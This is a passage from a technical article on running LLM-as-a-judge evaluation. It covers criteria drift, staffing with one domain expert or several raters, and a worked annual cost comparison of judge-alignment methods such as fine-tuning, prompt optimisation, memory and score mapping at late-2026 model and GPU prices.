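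Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Their study can't confirm this, since each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Netflix's writers agreed more after eight rounds, which suggests that criteria can become stable enough to be useful. But writers who agree now may not apply the same standard a year later, and Netflix says its rubrics for synopses change as its standards evolve.

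Criteria drift also makes an alert harder to interpret, because agreement can fall even when the judge hasn't changed. A team can find the cause by keeping about 50 old items and having both the raters and the judge score them again, without showing the raters their earlier labels.

| Cause of the lower agreement | Raters' new labels on old items | Judge's new verdicts on old items |
|---|---|---|
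| New kinds of items | about the same | about the same |
| A change in the underlying model | about the same | different |
| A change in people's criteria | different | about the same |

New items require new labels, a changed model requires retuning, and changed criteria require the team to decide which standard is right. A few changed labels are normal, so the team should compare the number of changes with how often raters usually contradict themselves.

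### Staffing a judge programme

Netflix's approach requires experts in writing to set and revise the criteria, an operations team to train raters, and the raters to apply the criteria. It also requires engineers to run the tuning and the production system, someone to approve each new rubric, and someone with statistical training to analyse the weekly samples and the A/B test.

A small team can combine most of these roles. Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), based on work with more than 30 companies, gives the central role to one "principal domain expert". The expert reviews a dataset, and the team fixes the product errors found in the review before building a judge. The team then tests the judge against the expert and edits the prompt until they agree often enough. Next, it analyses the remaining errors to see where a specialised judge would help. The team repeats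 the process after a major change or as part of a periodic review.

For each item, the expert answers yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique explaining the answer. Willison (2024), summarizing Husain's method, explains that one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent.

| Task | Netflix's explanation judges | Small team with one expert |
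|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | several writing experts | the expert |
| First labelled set | about 900 items | 30 to 50 items |
| Labelling new items | at least three raters per item | the expert |
| Improving the rubric | RART | manual edits to the prompt |
| Checking for drift | about 300 items a week during tests | periodic review |
| Approving changes | a human reviewer | the expert |

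The range of 30 to 50 items comes from Google's guide for web developers, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*. Its companion page, *Build an expert judge*, calls 30 high-quality expert labels "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. That is sensible advice for teaching a judge the right standard, since more labels from non-experts would only teach it their standard more precisely. But 30 labels are too few to measure agreement well. If the judge matches the expert on 85% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for 900 labels.

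An expert who spends three minutes on each verdict and critique can finish 40 items in two hours. This is a reasonable start for a product that has one clear owner and whose failures do little harm. Netflix has more reason to use several raters, because its judges' verdicts take effect without human approval and one explanation can reach many members.

With a single expert, the team can't measure how much qualified people disagree, so it can't calculate a threshold like Netflix's. It can instead ask the expert to re-rate some old items after a few weeks. If the expert repeats only 90% of the earlier verdicts, a judge that agrees with the expert on 88% of items has little room for improvement. The team also depends on that expert's availability, so the written critiques are especially valuable if the expert leaves.

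## What each method costs over a year: a worked example

Suppose a company's judge runs overnight and scores 100,000 support replies a month from 1 to 5, using one rubric. The company refreshes the judge at the end of every quarter and moves it to a new backbone once a year. At late-2026 prices, the alignment runs cost less than $100 a year with any method. Nearly all of the total cost comes from expert labels, staff time and the judgements.

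### The formula

The annual cost is

C = pL₀ + a + R(pL + a) + Ba + Vc + H + wS.

The company pays p for each human label. It needs L₀ labels at the start and L more at each of R refreshes. An alignment run costs a, and each of the B backbone changes requires one extra run on the existing labels. The year's V judgements cost c each. Hosting costs H, and staff work S hours at an hourly wage of w.

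Here R is 4, B is 1 and V is 1.2 million. Each judgement uses 2,000 input tokens, including the rubric, and 100 output tokens. Every method also gets 100 held-out labels at the start and 100 each quarter, except where the labels for correcting averages already serve as a test. If the judge agrees with experts on 85% of items, 100 labels measure that rate to within about 7 percentage points.

### Late-2026 prices

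An expert label costs $5 in this example, based on three minutes of work at $100 an hour. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and grade AI systems, lists an average rate of $90 an hour, up from the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. Work similar to labelling for a judge pays somewhat less. Mercor's advertisement *Business Domain Expert* offers $60 to $80 an hour for ranking model outputs.

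The buyer pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its revenue. At that share, an expert who earns $60 to $80 an hour would cost the buyer about $86 to $133 an hour. The example also assumes that the company's own staff cost $100 an hour.

Prices for model calls vary much more. The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for GPT-6 Luna, whose price comes from a separate OpenAI price list. Anthropic halves its prices for batches that can wait, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates, so the overnight judge's calls cost half the list price.

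| Models | Price per million tokens, input / output | One judgement at once | One judgement overnight | 1.2 million overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.02 | $0.01 | $12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.005 | $0.0025 | $3,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00025 | $0.000125 | $150 |

A company that trains its own judge usually has to host it too. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. An open model avoids this problem but needs a GPU.

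Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives another estimate of $2.95 for late November. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October. This example uses $4.50 because a company with one small judge is unlikely to get a bulk discount.

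The judge would leave such a GPU idle almost all the time. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports a speed of 8,973 tokens a second on one H100. At that speed, a year's 2.52 billion tokens take 78 hours, or less than 1% of the year. A smaller trained judge would run at a different speed, but even if it were many times slower, the GPU would still be idle most of the year. Renting the GPU for one hour each night costs $1,640 a year, while keeping it on all year costs $39,400.

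### The bill for each method

The trained judge is a small open model, and every other method uses a mid-priced model such as Sonnet 5.5. Fine-tuning and a small adapter share a row because their labels, hosting and staff are the same in this example. The label counts include the held-out sets.

| Method | Labels at start / each quarter | Cost of labels | Alignment runs | Judgements and hosting | Staff | Total |
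|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or adapter | 1,600 / 400 | $16,000 | $40 | $1,640 | $16,000 | $33,700 |
| Prompt optimiser | 300 / 150 | $4,500 | $60 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $17,600 |
| Memory | 150 / 125 | $3,250 | $0.18 | $8,400 | $4,000 | $15,700 |
| Score mapping | 200 / 150 | $4,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Corrected averages | 200 / 200 | $5,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
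| Five runs per reply | 100 / 100 | $2,500 | $0 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $19,500 |

The staff costs are the least certain figures because they are based on assumed hours. A trained judge takes 80 hours to set up and 16 for each of the five later runs. The prompt optimiser takes 40 hours to set up and 12 per later run. Those 12 hours are in line with the one to two days that Wang and Meyerzon report for adapting Dropbox's judge to a new model. Memory and corrected averages each take 20 hours to set up and 4 per later run, and the other two methods each take 10 and 2.

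The methods solve different problems, so the table doesn't show which is the best value. Score mapping is the cheapest but can't improve a judge's ranking, and correcting the averages doesn't change individual verdicts. Companies can also combine methods for less than the sum of their totals. For example, they can use the held-out labels for a prompt optimiser to correct the judge's averages, if those labels are a random sample of replies.

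Training itself is cheap. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, the company charges for the number of tokens in the training data multiplied by the number of passes. CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* lists supervised LoRA training on a model of up to 16 billion parameters at $0.48 per million tokens. Three passes over 1,500 examples of 2,100 tokens each would therefore cost $4.54, slightly less than one expert label. DPO would cost a few times more, but would still hardly affect the total.

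This example assumes a low label count for the adapter. The FairBotBench adapters used 28,845 ratings per dimension, which would cost about $16,000 at 20 seconds per rating and $100 an hour, before any refresh. Labels can cost far more when a company monitors its judge closely. At the same hourly rate, Netflix's 30 hours of rating a week would come to $156,000 a year.

Memory has the cheapest alignment run of any method that changes the judge's verdicts, but its judgements are expensive. Fifty labels cost $250, so the gap of up to $5 per run that Databricks measured between MemAlign and the prompt optimisers hardly affects the budget. Guidelines and stored cases that add 4,500 tokens to every prompt cost $5,400 a year. Above about 135,000 judgements a month, the prompt optimiser is cheaper than memory. That threshold falls to about 34,000 with the most expensive models and rises to about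 2.7 million with the cheapest.

The company pays for every run, so five full runs per reply bring the total to $19,500. An early-stopping panel like MagicSchool's might average 1.08 runs per reply, which would lower the total to about $7,700.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at the prices in that test, using Gemini instead would save $16,800 over 1.2 million judgements. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* describes a larger saving at Shopify, which cut the cost of a task by a factor of about 75 by moving it from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model with an optimised prompt. The task was not judging, and DSPy uses the example to promote its own optimiser, but it shows why a company should test a cheap model first.

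### What the waiting costs

An expert who adds ten comments one at a time and checks the effect of each would wait about seven minutes in total for ten MemAlign runs. Ten runs of a prompt optimiser would take between 1.5 and 14 hours at the speeds Databricks measured. Each hour the expert waits costs $100, which is 20 times the cost of the most expensive of these runs.

MemAlign's search adds up to a second to each judgement, or up to about 28 hours a month for 100,000 judgements. This delay is harmless if the judge runs overnight, because each night's 3,333 replies add less than an hour in total and the judge can process many at once. But if the judge has to approve each reply before the customer sees it, the customer waits up to a second longer for every reply.

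### When a trained judge becomes cheaper

A trained judge costs more to prepare than an optimised prompt but less per judgement. In the first year, it needs 2,300 more labels ($11,500) and 60 more staff hours ($6,000), while its alignment runs cost $20 less. That makes a difference of $17,480 before hosting. The company recovers this money only if it would otherwise pay a lot for each judgement. Against Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra overnight, the break-even volume is

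(17,480 + 1,640) / 0.01 = 1.9 million judgements a year,

or about 160,000 a month. At the example's 100,000 a month, the frontier model with an optimised prompt costs $26,600 in the first year, about $7,100 less than the trained judge.

The table gives the monthly break-even volumes for the three price levels. Running a judge live means paying full price for model calls and keeping a GPU on at all hours, unless a provider hosts the trained judge and charges only by the token. The last column assumes such a provider charges Together AI's February list price for gpt-oss-120b, which comes to $0.00036 per judgement.

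| Alternative with an optimised prompt | Overnight, GPU rented nightly | Live, GPU always on | Live, pay per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 160,000 | 240,000 | 74,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | 690,000 | 950,000 | 310,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | never | never | never |

At these prices, training never saves money compared with the cheapest closed models. Even a fully used GPU costs about $0.00029 per judgement, more than the $0.00025 for a live call to Haiku 5.5. A cheaper rental would reverse that small gap, but the savings would cover the cost of the extra labels only at enormous volumes.

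These figures compare the costs of judges that agree equally well with the experts. If only a trained judge reaches the required agreement, the company has to train one whatever the volume. If the cheapest closed model reaches it with an optimised prompt, the company has no financial reason to train one.

### The methods against the five resources

In the next table, "m" marks a figure that a study measured or used, and "e" marks an estimate. Label counts exclude held-out sets, and hours cover the first year.

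| Method | Human labels at start | Compute per alignment run | Added wait per judgement | Upkeep | People and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,500 (m) | $5 to $8 (e); 1.5 to 4 hours for large models (m) | none (e) | 300 labels a quarter; retrain for a new backbone (e) | engineer who can train models, 160 hours (e) |
| Adapter | 9,615 items with three ratings each (m); 1,500 (e) | $5 to $8 (e) | almost none (e) | as for fine-tuning (e) | as for fine-tuning (e) |
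| Prompt optimiser | 200 (e) | $1 to $5, 9 to 85 minutes (m) | depends on prompt length (e) | 50 labels a quarter (e); one to two days for a new backbone (m) | engineer who can write a metric, 100 hours (e) |
| Memory | 50 (m) | $0.03, 40 seconds (m) | 0.8 to 1 second (m) | 25 comments a quarter; merge and delete rules (e) | expert who explains verdicts, some engineering, 40 hours (e) |
| Score mapping | 100 (e) | under 10 milliseconds on a laptop (m) | none (e) | 50 labels a quarter; refit for a new backbone (e) | basic statistics, 20 hours (e) |
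| Corrected averages | 200 (e) | seconds (e) | none (e) | new random sample of 200 each quarter (e) | someone with statistical training, 40 hours (e) |
| Five runs | none (e) | none (e) | the slowest of five parallel runs (e) | check on held-out labels (e) | engineer, 20 hours (e) |

In the annual totals, each run of the prompt optimiser costs $10. This is higher than the $1 to $5 that Databricks measured, because Databricks used at most 50 examples and this scenario uses 200.

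### Two other users

A three-person team with no labels has to produce them itself. Suppose it needs only 5,000 judgements a month, with 50 held-out labels at the start and 25 more each quarter. If it trains a judge, it rents a GPU for only one hour a week. Its bills are then so small that most of the cost is the team's own time.

A regulated firm that can't send data to an outside model has to run an open model on machines it controls. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's reserved H100s at $5.97 an hour each. At that rate, running one GPU all year in the firm's own cloud account costs $52,300, whichever method the firm chooses. The totals below still assume 100,000 judgements a month.

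| Method | Original company | Three-person team: own time | Three-person team: bills | Regulated firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or adapter | $33,700 | 303 hours | $270 | $84,300 |
| Prompt optimiser | $17,600 | 128 hours | $210 | $66,900 |
| Memory | $15,700 | 55 hours | $420 | $59,500 |
| Score mapping | $9,000 | 43 hours | $150 | $58,300 |
| Corrected averages | $12,000 | 90 hours | $150 | $61,300 |
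| Five runs per reply | $19,500 | 28 hours | $750 | $56,800 |

For the small team, training a judge would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. The first result would also come later, because 1,500 labels take 75 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for MemAlign's first 50 comments. Hiring freelancers to label could save some of that time. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* gives an average rate of $31 an hour for freelance AI trainers. But freelancers don't know what the team considers a good reply, so someone on the team would still have to write the guidelines and check the labels.

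For the regulated firm, running the judge five times per reply goes from the second most expensive method to the cheapest. The firm has already paid for a GPU that would otherwise sit idle, and five runs use less than 5% of its capacity. For the same reason, the longer prompts that a memory needs add almost nothing to the cost. Training is still the most expensive method, because hosting now costs the same for every method and a trained judge no longer saves money on each judgement. If the firm's experts cost $200 an hour, the extra cost of training over a prompt optimiser rises from $17,500 to $29,000.

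The firm should first check what the rules forbid. If they only require processing within a certain country, a closed model may still be an option. Anthropic charges 10% more for processing within the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on its newer models. Either surcharge would add $300 a year to the original company's $3,000 for model calls. If the rules instead require the firm to rent a whole machine with eight H100s, the hosting bill rises to $418,000.

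### Which assumptions reverse the order

In the original example, an optimised prompt on a frontier model is cheaper than a trained judge at 100,000 judgements a month. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new break-even volume for overnight use. Where that volume is below 100,000, the trained judge is cheaper.

| Changed assumption | Break-even, judgements a month |
|---|---|
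| None | 160,000 |
| Labels cost $138 an hour, Mercor's average rate plus its margin | 196,000 |
| Labels cost $48 an hour, the average for freelance AI trainers plus the same margin | 110,000 |
| The company already has the labels it needs at the start | 105,000 |
| Training takes no more staff time than prompt optimisation | 109,000 |
| Half of the frontier model's prompt comes from a cache | 260,000 |
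| The frontier model writes 1,000 tokens per judgement instead of 100 | 57,000 |
| Second year, with only refreshes to pay for | 72,000 |

The length of the frontier model's output has the largest effect. A model that reasons before each verdict can easily write 1,000 tokens, and its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. In that case, a trained judge that outputs only a verdict saves money at fairly modest volumes. Caching lowers the frontier model's cost because the rubric is the same for every reply, and Anthropic charges only 2.5% of the normal input price to reread cached text with Fable 5.2.

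From the second year on, the trained judge would cost about $3,400 a year less than the frontier model, so recovering the first year's extra $7,100 would take about two more years. Prices could easily change in that time. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra but $8 and $40 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPU rents have recently risen. If both trends continue, the savings may never cover the trained judge's initial cost at this volume.
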